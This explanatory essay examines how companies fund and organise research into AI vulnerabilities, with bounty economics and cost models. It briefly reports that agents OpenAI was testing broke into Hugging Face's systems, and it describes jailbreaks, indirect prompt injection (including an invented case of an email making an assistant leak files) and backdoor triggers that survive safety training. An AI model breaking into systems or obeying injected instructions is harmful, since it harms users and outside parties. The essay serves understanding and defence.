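# Should companies fund research into AI vulnerabilities and countermeasures, and how is that research organised?

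## AI vulnerabilities, countermeasures and the ways companies pay for research on them

An AI vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make an AI system act against the intent of its developer or user, or extract something the system should protect. For example, a stranger may be able to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, or a sentence in someone else's document may cause an office assistant to leak its user's files. A countermeasure is anything that removes such a weakness or limits the harm from it.

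Companies that build AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ staff to look for vulnerabilities and devise countermeasures. They also pay people outside the company to do this work, from professional testers to students. Much of it is red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with permission. An outside researcher is anyone who tests a company's system but is not an employee of the company, whether or not the company pays them.

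### How a model's weakness differs from a software bug

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, describe common software vulnerabilities as isolated mistakes that small code changes often repair. A missing input check or a wrongly set access rule, for example, can usually be traced to specific lines of code, which a programmer can then correct in a patch.

A language model's misbehaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit a very large body of data, not from a line of code that someone wrote. The workshop report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) traces a model's weaknesses to the interaction between its training data and its training algorithm, which developers can rarely predict before training is finished. Repairing a weakness may require expensive retraining and may also make the model worse at honest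 requests, and some weaknesses cannot feasibly be repaired. According to Sinha and colleagues, for example, researchers have known for over a decade that slightly altered pictures fool image classifiers, but have made little progress on a fix.

The weakness is also often statistical, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, so an attack may work on only some attempts. Suppose an input gets past a model's training 30 times in 100, and retraining brings that down to 2 in 100. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Whether the flaw counts as fixed depends on how many attempts the developer expects attackers to make, a question that seldom comes up with a missing input check.

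Retraining a model can reintroduce a weakness that had been fixed, or create a new one, because it changes the same parameters that the fix depended on. A test that finds no weaknesses therefore applies only to the version tested, as of the date of the test.

Weaknesses can also carry over from one company's model to another's. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) took attacks that had succeeded in a public competition and replayed them against the other models in the contest. Enough of them worked for the paper to warn of correlated failures, in which many products fall to the same attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which studied a later competition, identified 63 nearly identical submissions that between them worked on 21 of 41 tested behaviours, across nine models. These results need careful interpretation because the 2026 paper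 computed its transfer rates mostly from attacks on the less robust models, and contestants may have converged on templates they already knew. The 2023 workshop report also notes that an attack may stop working from one version of a model to the next if the company updates it continually or customers adapt their own copies. A report that one company buys may therefore describe a flaw in a rival's product as well, but be out of date for the company's own product by the next release.

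The contrast between AI and conventional software is not absolute. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general, and to the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure but entrenched system that networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. In both cases the industry blocks known attacks and makes new ones harder to carry out. They conclude that AI testing belongs inside existing security practice, and participants in the 2023 workshop likewise saw no need for a separate set of processes. Others want dedicated reporting centres and bounty rules for AI because they think it differs too much from conventional software.

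Most companies have not taken a position. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents and 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws.

### The main kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the taxonomy that most of the field refers to. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on generative systems by the attacker's goal: putting the system out of service, turning it against its purpose, obtaining private information, or bypassing the limits on its use.

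A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. It matters most for agents, which use a model to take actions such as browsing the web or running code.

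Training data extraction recovers text that a model memorised during training, which can include names, addresses and phone numbers. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds material to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, sometimes only when a chosen word or phrase appears. Researchers have found that hidden triggers planted in a model that others build on can survive both a customer's further training and additional safety training.

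In model theft, which the taxonomy calls model extraction, the attacker queries a model repeatedly to learn about its design or parameters. Copying the parameters from the company's servers is an ordinary break-in, which NIST leaves to conventional security.

### The main kinds of countermeasure

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or train it on attacks so that it learns to resist them. They can filter its inputs and outputs, usually with other models. They can also limit its permissions and monitor its use, blocking people who abuse it and fixing weaknesses as they find them. To counter poisoning, they can verify that downloaded data has not changed since its publisher released it, and try to screen out suspicious samples.

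Each of these has known limits. Filters can themselves be attacked, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Making a model more robust can make it less accurate. More fundamentally, the algorithms behind today's AI systems lack the mathematical proofs of security under stated conditions that modern cryptography often has, so a defence has to earn trust by surviving attempts to break it. Many defences that looked strong at first failed soon after. Whoever proposes a defence should therefore also pay for a serious attack on it, which makes good research on countermeasures expensive.

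Permissions are especially important because they can still help after the model has failed. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping data and commands separate, which is why the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the comparison is misleading. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that companies should reduce the risk and the damage instead of hoping for a fix. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

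### One flaw, from discovery to publication

In an invented case, a doctoral student is testing an assistant that reads e-mail and drafts replies. Using accounts she set up herself, she finds that a message from a stranger can get the assistant to send that stranger one of her private files. The attack works in 12 of 40 attempts.

She has no contract with the developer, and its terms of service forbid bypassing its protections. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies have suspended researchers' accounts during good-faith work without warning or any chance to appeal. This developer, however, offers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its systems in good faith and within stated rules. She runs enough trials to be sure and then stops.

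*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that a useful report gives the model, its version, how the tester reached it (through a website or another firm's product, for example) and the tester's location. Most forms had a field for only the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box. The student includes all these details in her report, along with her success rate and the date on which she hopes to publish.

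Her report goes into triage, where the company's staff sort incoming reports into valid, invalid and duplicate, and rank the valid ones by severity. They reproduce the leak, then check that nobody reported it earlier and that it falls within scope, the list of systems and kinds of flaw the company's bounty pays for. They rank it high because it could expose private files, and they approve her payment before anything in the product has changed.

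The company fixes the flaw in stages. Within two days the assistant starts asking the user before it sends a file to a new address, and a week later a filter begins to catch messages like the student's. The team retrains the model for its next version, which it also tests on everyday e-mail to check that the model hasn't become worse at its job. After these changes the attack works once in 200 attempts. The company records the flaw as mitigated but keeps the case open.

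She and the company have agreed on coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately first and publishing it after the developer has had time to fix it. She wonders whether rival assistants have the same flaw. The developer has not told its competitors, which is typical. Longpre and colleagues found in 2026 little evidence that developers pass reports to one another, even where their models could plausibly share the weakness. So she fills in forms for two more companies. After 90 days she publishes an account of what the attack achieved, but leaves out the text that made it work. If the flaw had been in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer could have released a better version but could not have recalled the copies people already had.

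### Ways to pay

The student's reward came from a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report within stated rules. Bounties vary a good deal, and the Algorithmic Justice League, a US non-profit that studies harms from automated systems, listed "design levers" for them. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reproduces the list and applies it to programmes that reward reports of bias.

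Organisers of this research may offer no pay, bounties, temporary contracts or a salary. They may let researchers publish after a fixed delay without asking anyone, require them to coordinate disclosure with the company, or require them to stay silent. Organisers also decide whether to admit everyone or only invited researchers, whether to run the programme continuously or for a few weeks, and how many kinds of flaw to accept. Outsiders most easily overlook the choice of how much access to give testers. "Closed box" testers work with what the public can use, while "open box" testers also get material such as documentation or source code and can test more deeply.

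A programme's name is a poor guide to these settings. For example, all five bias bounties that Kucenko and colleagues found were contests with a deadline. Two let participants publish after a set delay, and the public rules of the other three did not make clear whether participants could publish.

The table lists the usual terms for six ways of paying, though individual agreements depart from them. The Algorithmic Justice League's levers do not cover the last two rows. A grant pays a researcher to carry out proposed work. A pooled fund takes money from several companies or other donors and distributes it through a common body.

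| Way to pay | Who chooses the question | What triggers payment | Who sees the result | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The company | Employment, whatever the team finds | The company | The company decides |
| Contracted testers | The company, in the contract | Completion of the agreed work, whatever the testers find | The company and the testers | The company; the testers if the contract allows it |
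| Bug bounty | The researcher, within the company's scope | A valid report that nobody filed earlier | The company, the researcher and any platform that runs the bounty | The researcher, if the disclosure rule permits |
| Contest | The organiser, who sets targets and scoring | A winning score or a set goal, before the deadline | The organiser, the judges and often the sponsors | Usually the organiser; entrants under the contest's rules |
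| Grant | The researcher proposes and the funder selects | Approval of the proposal, sometimes in instalments | The researcher first, then the funder and readers | Usually the researcher |
| Pooled fund | The common body, within limits the donors agree | An award by that body | The recipient and the fund, often all the donors | Usually the recipient, under the fund's terms |

A company that pays testers a salary bears the risk that they find nothing. Bounty hunters bear that risk themselves, because they are paid only if they are the first to report a flaw. The method of payment also affects what people work on. Bounties reward finding flaws small enough to describe in a report. Developing a new training method or a safer design for agents may take a year and fail, so it usually needs a salary, a contract or a grant.

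### The question in dispute

Companies already pay for some of this research, but people disagree about whether they should pay for more, who should control the money, and what it should fund. Some argue that companies should fund the research out of self-interest, since it costs them less than the breaches, lost customers and emergency repairs it prevents. Others answer that companies will spend too little unless law or outside pressure makes them spend more, because much of the harm from a failure falls on people outside the company. Another objection is that a company that profits from a system should not also choose what researchers test, see the results first and decide what the public learns. Some people also argue that developers already know of more weaknesses than they can repair, and that the money would do more good if spent on countermeasures and safer designs than on finding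 more flaws.

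## The view that such research pays for itself

A company that takes this view funds research into the weaknesses of its AI systems because it expects to lose more money without it, whether or not it feels any public duty. It also has a reason to stop at some point, because each round of testing tends to prevent less damage than the last.

### What the company gets for its money

The most obvious return on this research is avoided losses. When attackers exploit a flaw, the company may have to pay for an investigation, emergency engineering, fines and compensation. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) cites IBM's estimate that the average data breach cost nearly $5 million in 2024. Weak security can also delay a company's own work. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement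 learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to harden its research environments and test them with attacks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Such a delay harms the company itself when it is racing competitors to market.

Another return is customers' trust, which OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* (2025) gave as a reason for raising the company's bounties. *Dangerous Games* (Fedele and Roner, 2020) reviews economic models of security spending. In several of them, a company that suffers an attack loses customers to rivals that escaped, so good security wins sales as well as preventing losses. The effect may be weaker for AI, because attacks often carry over from one company's model to another's, and a customer who leaves after a leak can't be sure that the next assistant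 would have resisted the same attack.

Repair should also be cheaper before release. A developer that finds a weakness early can fix it during ordinary training and testing. Later it may need an emergency filter, then retraining, then a check that customers' products still work with the new version. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, an account of a company-wide search for flaws, illustrates one difficulty of late repair. Follow-up checks found a gap between the patches engineers had merged into the code and the fixes running across the company's systems. The account doesn't give the costs of early or late repair, so the saving is plausible but unmeasured. The argument depends less on such figures for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

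Finally, outside research gives a company skills it cannot hire. Some of the best attackers have other jobs or prefer to stay independent, and a company may need a rare speciality for only a few weeks. Government testers may have expertise in weapons or foreign hackers that a private employer would struggle to recruit. OpenAI says its joint work with government institutes in the United States and Britain, which included attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse, has improved its products.

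### How much to spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed the standard model of this decision in 2002. As Callegaro and colleagues describe it, the model starts from the company's expected loss, *p* × *v* × *ℓ*, where *p* is the probability that an attack occurs, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds against the existing protection, and *ℓ* is the loss if it does. If the chance of an attack is 80%, half of all attacks succeed, and a success costs $10 million, the expected loss is $4 million.

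The company can then spend *z* on further security to lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers this chance, but by less than the dollar before it. The company chooses *z* to minimise the sum of this spending and its remaining expected loss.

Suppose that spending *z* million dollars cuts the expected loss from 4 million to 4/(1 + *z*) million.

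| Spending *z* ($ million) | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The total is lowest at *z* = 1. Calculus gives the same answer, because an extra dollar of spending prevents 4/(1 + *z*)² dollars of expected loss, which is four dollars at the start and one dollar at *z* = 1. Beyond that point, each extra dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss. The company therefore stops there, with an expected loss of $2 million remaining, even though it could afford to reduce it further. It is $1 million better off than if it had spent nothing.

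In this example the company spends 25% of its original expected loss, and Fedele and Roner show that this is the maximum for this formula. If *L* is the expected loss in millions, the best spending is √*L* − 1. A company that expects to lose 100 million should spend 9 million, or 9%, and one that expects to lose 1 million or less should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broader families of formulas, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Mathematicians later extended this limit to a wider class of formulas with suitably diminishing returns.

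The 37% limit depends on how losses fall as spending rises. Fedele and Roner describe work by Jan Willemson on cases where every dollar prevents the same amount of loss until none is left. If each $1 million spent prevents $1.1 million of a $4 million loss, the company should spend about $3.6 million, or 91% of the loss. The limit also fails in cases Kjell Hausken studied, where early spending achieves little and later spending achieves more.

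Hausken's cases may describe AI models better, because attackers can keep trying. Cutting an attack's success rate from 30 in 100 to 2 in 100, as in the earlier example, still leaves an attacker with 100 attempts an 87% chance of success. If that improvement takes $1 million of research and a successful attack would cost $4 million, the expected loss falls only from about $4 million to about $3.5 million, and the money looks wasted. If another $1 million cuts the rate to 2 in 1,000, the attacker's chance drops to 18% and the expected loss to about $0.7 million. The company has then spent $2 million, half its original expected loss, and is about $1.3 million better off. These costs are invented, and the second million might not work so well. But a company that judges such research by its first results could stop just before the research starts to pay for itself.

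### A race for the same flaws

The Gordon-Loeb model leaves out the people who search for flaws. In 2024, Esther Gal-Or, Muhammad Zia Hydari and Rahul Telang included them in a game-theoretic model, which *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) restates and extends.

The company moves first, choosing a release date and posting two rewards, one for severe flaws and one for minor ones. A later release has fewer flaws, though the benefit of waiting shrinks with time. Researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search. Attackers look only for severe flaws, since minor ones are worth almost nothing to them. In the version that Oyama and colleagues use, expert researchers also concentrate on severe flaws and leave the minor ones to less skilled researchers.

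Each searcher weighs the prize, multiplied by the chance of finding the flaw first, against the cost of the effort. For an expert, the prize is the company's reward plus a gain in reputation. For an attacker, it is the illicit profit, less the risk of getting caught. Doubling the effort quadruples its cost, so nobody searches without limit. The company pays only for the first valid report of a flaw. If an attacker finds the flaw first, the company suffers the damage, discovers the flaw and patches it, and researchers can no longer claim a reward for it.

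Suppose eight experts, working for reputation alone, and two attackers all search equally hard for one severe flaw. The attackers have a 20% chance of finding it first. If a reward leads the experts to double their effort and the attackers don't change theirs, the formula that Oyama and colleagues use puts the attackers' chance at about 11%. With $5 million of damage at stake, the expected loss falls from $1 million to about $530,000. The experts now find the flaw first about 90% of the time, so the company saves money as long as the reward is below roughly $520,000. How much real researchers respond to higher rewards has to be measured.

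Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang proved two main results for the full game, in which attackers also adjust their effort. The first is that raising the reward for severe flaws makes researchers more successful and attackers less so. The second is that a programme with well-chosen positive rewards is more profitable for the company than no programme.

That argument supports bounties, but it is limited because it only compares a bounty with doing nothing. A company might do better by spending the same money on its own staff or on a safer design. The original game also leaves out the cost of reading reports, which Oyama and colleagues add. For AI models, the weakest assumption is that the race ends when somebody finds the flaw. A company that receives a report of a jailbreak may take months to train the weakness away and may never remove it entirely, while an attacker can use the same jailbreak without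 the company noticing. Finding a jailbreak before attackers do is therefore worth less to the company than finding an ordinary bug first.

### Whether a company can estimate its loss

Both models require the company to know what a successful attack would cost. The evidence is poor even for ordinary breaches. Callegaro and colleagues simplify their model partly because there is too little public data on losses, and Fedele and Roner note that companies tend to withhold information about attacks. Published averages describe stolen records and interrupted business, so they may be a bad guide to the losses from an agent that misuses its permissions or a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon. Even the developer may misjudge what its model can do, as OpenAI's president said his company had (The Next Web, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*).

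Bounty prices are also a poor guide to the losses that flaws cause. When OpenAI raised its rewards in November 2026, it gave the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577 with bonuses, though the harm from a stolen account had presumably not grown eightfold. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that one group of researchers had received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats, yet it lists reading users' messages as an example of an exceptional flaw, a class with a base reward of up to $100,000. Companies set rewards to attract researchers as well as to reflect damage, so they can change them a great deal without learning anything new about their losses.

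Still, a company can act sensibly on a rough estimate. In the worked example, the first million halves the expected loss, so it is worth spending if that loss is above 2 million. A company that guesses 4 million would spend 1 million. If the true figure is 16 million, it should have spent 3 million, and its mistake costs it 2 million. If the true figure is only 1 million, it should have spent nothing, and the mistake costs half a million. Under this formula, guessing four times too low is worse than guessing four times too high, which favours spending something when the expected loss is uncertain.

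Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Fedele and Roner describe a later paper in which Gordon and colleagues treat security spending as an option and reason that a company may do better to wait until it knows more about the threat, because it can't easily get the money back. Waiting is most attractive where attacks are rare. OpenAI argues that for AI-assisted attacks, waiting is now too dangerous. Defenders can use the newest models and give them direct access to their own code, but freely downloadable models are catching up, so this advantage will shrink. Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, urges other organisations to act immediately for much the same reason. If he is right about the timing, a company that waits for better data on losses will suffer breaches of its own in the meantime.

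Losses to other people do not enter the calculation at all unless they come back to the company through lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

### Whether the models describe research

In the Gordon-Loeb model, money buys protection directly, but money spent on research buys knowledge that someone still has to use. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* acknowledges that a "vulnerability report does not protect an organization." The company must also work out whether attackers can exploit the weakness, find the affected systems, and develop and deploy a fix.

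In the worked example, $1 million of spending prevents $2 million of expected loss. If the company spends that $1 million finding flaws, but repairs only those responsible for half of that loss, it prevents $1 million of loss and only breaks even before paying for the repairs.

OpenAI's company-wide search gives some idea of how much work lies between a finding and a repair. Its staff and AI agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% in a running system. Findings they did not reproduce were not all false alarms, because building a working test environment was a bottleneck. OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, but its *Defense Factory* warns that marking a finding as done does not mean anyone has independently verified the deployed fix.

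Longer-term research fits the model differently, because it can make all later protection cheaper. If a new training method doubled the effect of every dollar, the remaining loss would become 4/(1 + 2*z*). The company's best level of spending would fall slightly, to about $0.91 million, and its total cost would fall from $3 million to about $2.33 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $670,000 for the method, or more if the benefit lasts several years. But the benefit may not last. Callegaro and colleagues model security as decaying over time as technology changes, and an AI developer that retrains its models often may quickly lose the benefit of earlier work.

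The company must also choose projects before it knows which will succeed. By March 2025 OpenAI had reviewed over a thousand applications to its two-year-old cybersecurity grant programme and funded 28 projects, on subjects such as prompt injection and automated defence. One or two successes may pay for a portfolio like that, but neither model helps a company predict which projects will succeed. The self-interested case is therefore much easier to make for a month of testing on a finished product than for a new line of research.

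### OpenAI's security drive

The companies' behaviour is some evidence that they expect a return. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced another internal security sprint, a short period of concentrated work, with the security research firm Cathedral Systems. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's teams, using OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. OpenAI's stated reason is the outsiders' "differentiated expertise", which matches the argument that outside researchers have skills a company cannot hire. OpenAI raised its bug bounties at the same time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

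The previous sprint took a lot of staff time, though it is hard to know how much. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* reports that OpenAI assigned 25% of its product engineers to finding and fixing vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reports only that the company asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time. OpenAI, describing what seems to be the same sprint, mentions more than 250 people and over 100 service areas, and says the work took precedence over everything except critical business operations. In every version, engineers who could have been building products were looking for flaws instead, and a company under commercial pressure would not order that lightly.

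But OpenAI has reasons to publicise the work whether or not it saved money. It sells the models that did much of the searching and patching, and it ends its account by inviting readers to apply for access to them, install its security plugin and talk to its account team. The Tribune also reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models over six months, which could both protect essential services and win customers. The account includes no estimate of the losses avoided or the cost of the engineers' time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sprint paid for itself.

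Most of the work it describes was also on conventional software, where an engineer can write a patch and test it against a running service. OpenAI reports that it had to roll back only 0.53% of its fixes. A developer trying to train a jailbreak out of a model can't count on such reliable fixes, so it has less reason to expect that paying to find the weakness will save it money.

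## The view that companies left alone will spend too little

A company can estimate its losses correctly, spend the amount that minimises its own costs, and still spend less on AI vulnerabilities than would be best for everyone. People who expect this give four reasons. Some of the harm from an attack falls on outsiders, rivals can use a defence without having paid for it, buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, and companies racing to release new models lose ground if they delay. Economists and computer scientists developed most of these arguments for conventional software, and some apply to AI better than others.

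### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's decision that falls on others and does not appear in the company's accounts. A developer whose assistant leaks a customer's files may lose that customer, but if a jailbroken chatbot helps a fraudster, the victims may never have dealt with the developer and so cannot take their business elsewhere. In July 2026, the harm fell on an outside company when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

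The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The comparison supports holding companies responsible for harm, but it also suggests that total spending is a poor measure of whether they do enough.

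Anderson also repeats an example from the economist Hal Varian. Someone might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop attackers from using that computer to attack Amazon or Microsoft. In a later survey, Anderson and Moore compare this kind of insecurity to air pollution.

In 2015, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added outsiders' losses to the Gordon-Loeb model. In the earlier worked example, spending *z* million dollars cut the company's expected loss from $4 million to 4/(1 + *z*) million. Suppose the same attacks also give outsiders an expected loss of $5 million, which the company's spending reduces in the same proportion.

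| Spending *z* ($ million) | Company's remaining loss | Outsiders' remaining loss | Cost to the company | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 4.00 | 5.25 |

The company's own cost is lowest at *z* = 1, but the cost to everyone is lowest at *z* = 2. The company has no reason to spend the second million, because doing so would leave it about $330,000 worse off, even though outsiders would be about $830,000 better off.

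The 2015 paper also gives a limit on how far the two amounts can differ. For the families of formulas that Gordon and Loeb studied, counting outsiders' losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of those losses, however large they are. In the example, outsiders lose $5 million, so the limit is about $1.8 million. The actual increase is $1 million, or 20% of their loss. If outsiders stood to lose $45 million, the best level would rise from $1 million to $6 million, an increase of $5 million, or 11% of their loss.

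This limit can fail where early spending achieves little. In the earlier example of an attacker with 100 attempts, the chance of success was still 87% after the first million dollars of research but 18% after the second. Suppose that a successful attack costs the company $1 million and outsiders $5 million. If the company ignores outsiders' losses, it does best by spending nothing. The total cost to the company and outsiders, including the research, is about $6 million with no research, $6.2 million after the first million and $3.1 million after the second. The best level of spending for everyone is therefore $2 million, or 40% of the outsiders' loss.

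Eli Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, objects that an externality does not prove that a market has failed. He says a market fails only when people miss a trade that would benefit someone and hurt nobody. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can often bargain over such harms. In the worked example, outsiders could pay the company $500,000 to spend the second million, and both sides would gain. Economists long cited apple orchard pollination as an unpaid benefit, until one of them talked to farmers and found that they routinely paid beekeepers. Some externalities also don't affect the company's decision. If a $1 million filter would stop an attack completely, a company with $4 million at stake will buy it regardless of what outsiders stand to lose.

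A bank that uses an AI assistant could make such a bargain in its contract with the developer. Strangers could not easily do so, because a million people sharing the $830,000 saving would gain only 83 cents each, and none of them would know in advance who the victims will be. Dourado replies that organisations often arise to deal with scattered interests, as when a bar owner sets the smoking rule that customers value most. But a bar owner can charge customers for clean air, and nobody can collect a fee from everyone whom a jailbroken chatbot might help to defraud, so his objection is much stronger for harm to business customers than for harm to strangers.

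### Defences that rivals can use for free

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. A published training method that makes models resist jailbreaks is an example, since any developer can copy it.

Suppose such a method would cost $8 million to develop and save each of four companies $3 million. Together they would save $12 million, so the work is worth doing, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $5 million. If all four split the bill, each would pay $2 million and come out $1 million ahead. Three of them could also pay about $2.67 million each and still make a small profit, while the fourth got the method for nothing, so each company would prefer to let the other three pay. If two held out, the other two would have to pay $4 million each, which is more than they would save, and nobody would develop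 the method.

Four large companies can solve the problem of underspending with a contract under which nobody pays until all have signed. In *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs* (2005), the legal scholar Bruce Kobayashi concludes that collective organisations may be necessary to produce security information, and that protecting this information should be central to their design. Restricting it to members gives companies a reason to join, but would also withhold it from small developers that cannot afford the fee, whose models may need it most.

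A single company may also pay for something that benefits many others if it earns money from everyone who benefits. Dourado gives the example of a lighthouse, where passing ships are hard to charge but a harbour that collects docking fees gains when the lighthouse brings in more ships. Coase found that private builders put up most of Britain's new lighthouses in the seventeenth century. A cloud company that sells access to many developers' models might pay for a shared defence for a similar reason.

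The harm from free riding depends on how the companies' efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes three cases, in which reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the weakest member's effort, or the best member's effort.

Searching for flaws is closest to the total-effort case, because an extra tester may find something the others missed. Inventing a countermeasure is closer to the best-effort case, because once one team has found a good training method, weaker methods from other teams add little. Four companies might therefore do better to fund one strong project than four small ones.

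How much the weakest company matters depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster who needs help writing scam messages can use any capable model. If three models give in to 2, 2 and 30 attempts in 100, he will choose the third, so halving one of the lower figures does not protect his victims. A thief who wants the files in a particular person's e-mail account has to attack the assistant that person uses, so a rival's weak model matters less. It can still help him if the two models share flaws, because he can develop an attack on the weak model and then try it on the stronger one.

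A flaw that many models share therefore combines Varian's cases. One good research project may be enough to produce the defence, but people who want to misuse a model can choose one that lacks it, so the public stays exposed to that misuse until every capable developer has adopted the defence. More spending by the leading company will not help much if other companies ignore the result.

### Buyers who cannot judge security

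In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones can drive the good ones off the market. Anderson illustrates the idea with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either kind will offer $2,000, but at that price only the owners of lemons will sell. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

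Akerlof's own example has a more extreme outcome. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. At any price *p*, owners offer only cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that average car at three-quarters of *p*, so they refuse to pay *p*. No cars are sold, although every sale would have benefited both sides at some price.

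Anderson applied Akerlof's argument to security products. An AI developer that spends heavily on resisting attacks has to charge more or earn less, and a customer comparing two chatbots can see the higher price but not the better security. Akerlof also points out that when buyers judge sellers by a group average, most of the reward for one seller's quality goes to the group. If the public thinks that all AI assistants leak data, a developer that fixes its own assistant also slightly improves its competitors' reputations.

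Akerlof described several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences. A developer could promise to compensate customers for certain leaks, which would be expensive if its product were insecure. Brand names may work better for a large company, since a scandal about its chatbot could hurt sales of its other products. But this works only if customers learn of the failure and know whom to blame. Someone whose stolen file turns up months later may never find out which system leaked it.

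A more basic objection is that the seller may not know how secure the product is either. In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Ian Grigg (2008) compares security products to burglar alarms. The owner can check that an alarm beeps, but not that it will prevent burglaries, and even a real break-in is a poor guide to what the next burglar will try. Grigg argues that buyers and sellers who know so little copy one another's "best practices", whether or not these improve security, partly to limit the further consequences of a failure, such as blame.

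Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) cites a survey that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned from the research firm Forrester. Nearly all the companies surveyed rated their security controls as equally effective, even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. This is good evidence that buyers are poorly informed, but it does not show how much sellers know. The post acknowledges that the survey cannot settle the disagreement with Anderson.

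Both accounts partly fit AI developers. Developers know more than their customers because they have their own test results and the reports that researchers have sent them, but they do not know how often an untried attack would succeed. Publishing the information they already have would help buyers, but someone must pay for tests to produce the information that nobody has.

### The race to release

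Anderson attributes the software industry's habit of releasing insecure products to the rewards for being early to market. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers who have built their work around it find it expensive to switch. The first company to become popular may therefore win most of the market, so he argues that it is rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security can also deter the outside developers whose programs make a platform attractive.

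Suppose two AI companies could each spend another month testing a model, which would save each of them $2 million in later losses. If only one tests, its rival releases first and takes $3 million of its profit.

| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | +2 | −1 |
| Company releases now | +3 | 0 |

The figures are the company's gain in millions of dollars, compared with what it would get if both companies released now. Whatever its rival does, the company gains more by releasing now. Both companies therefore release now and gain nothing, although each would have gained $2 million if both had tested. This can happen even if an attack would harm no outsiders.

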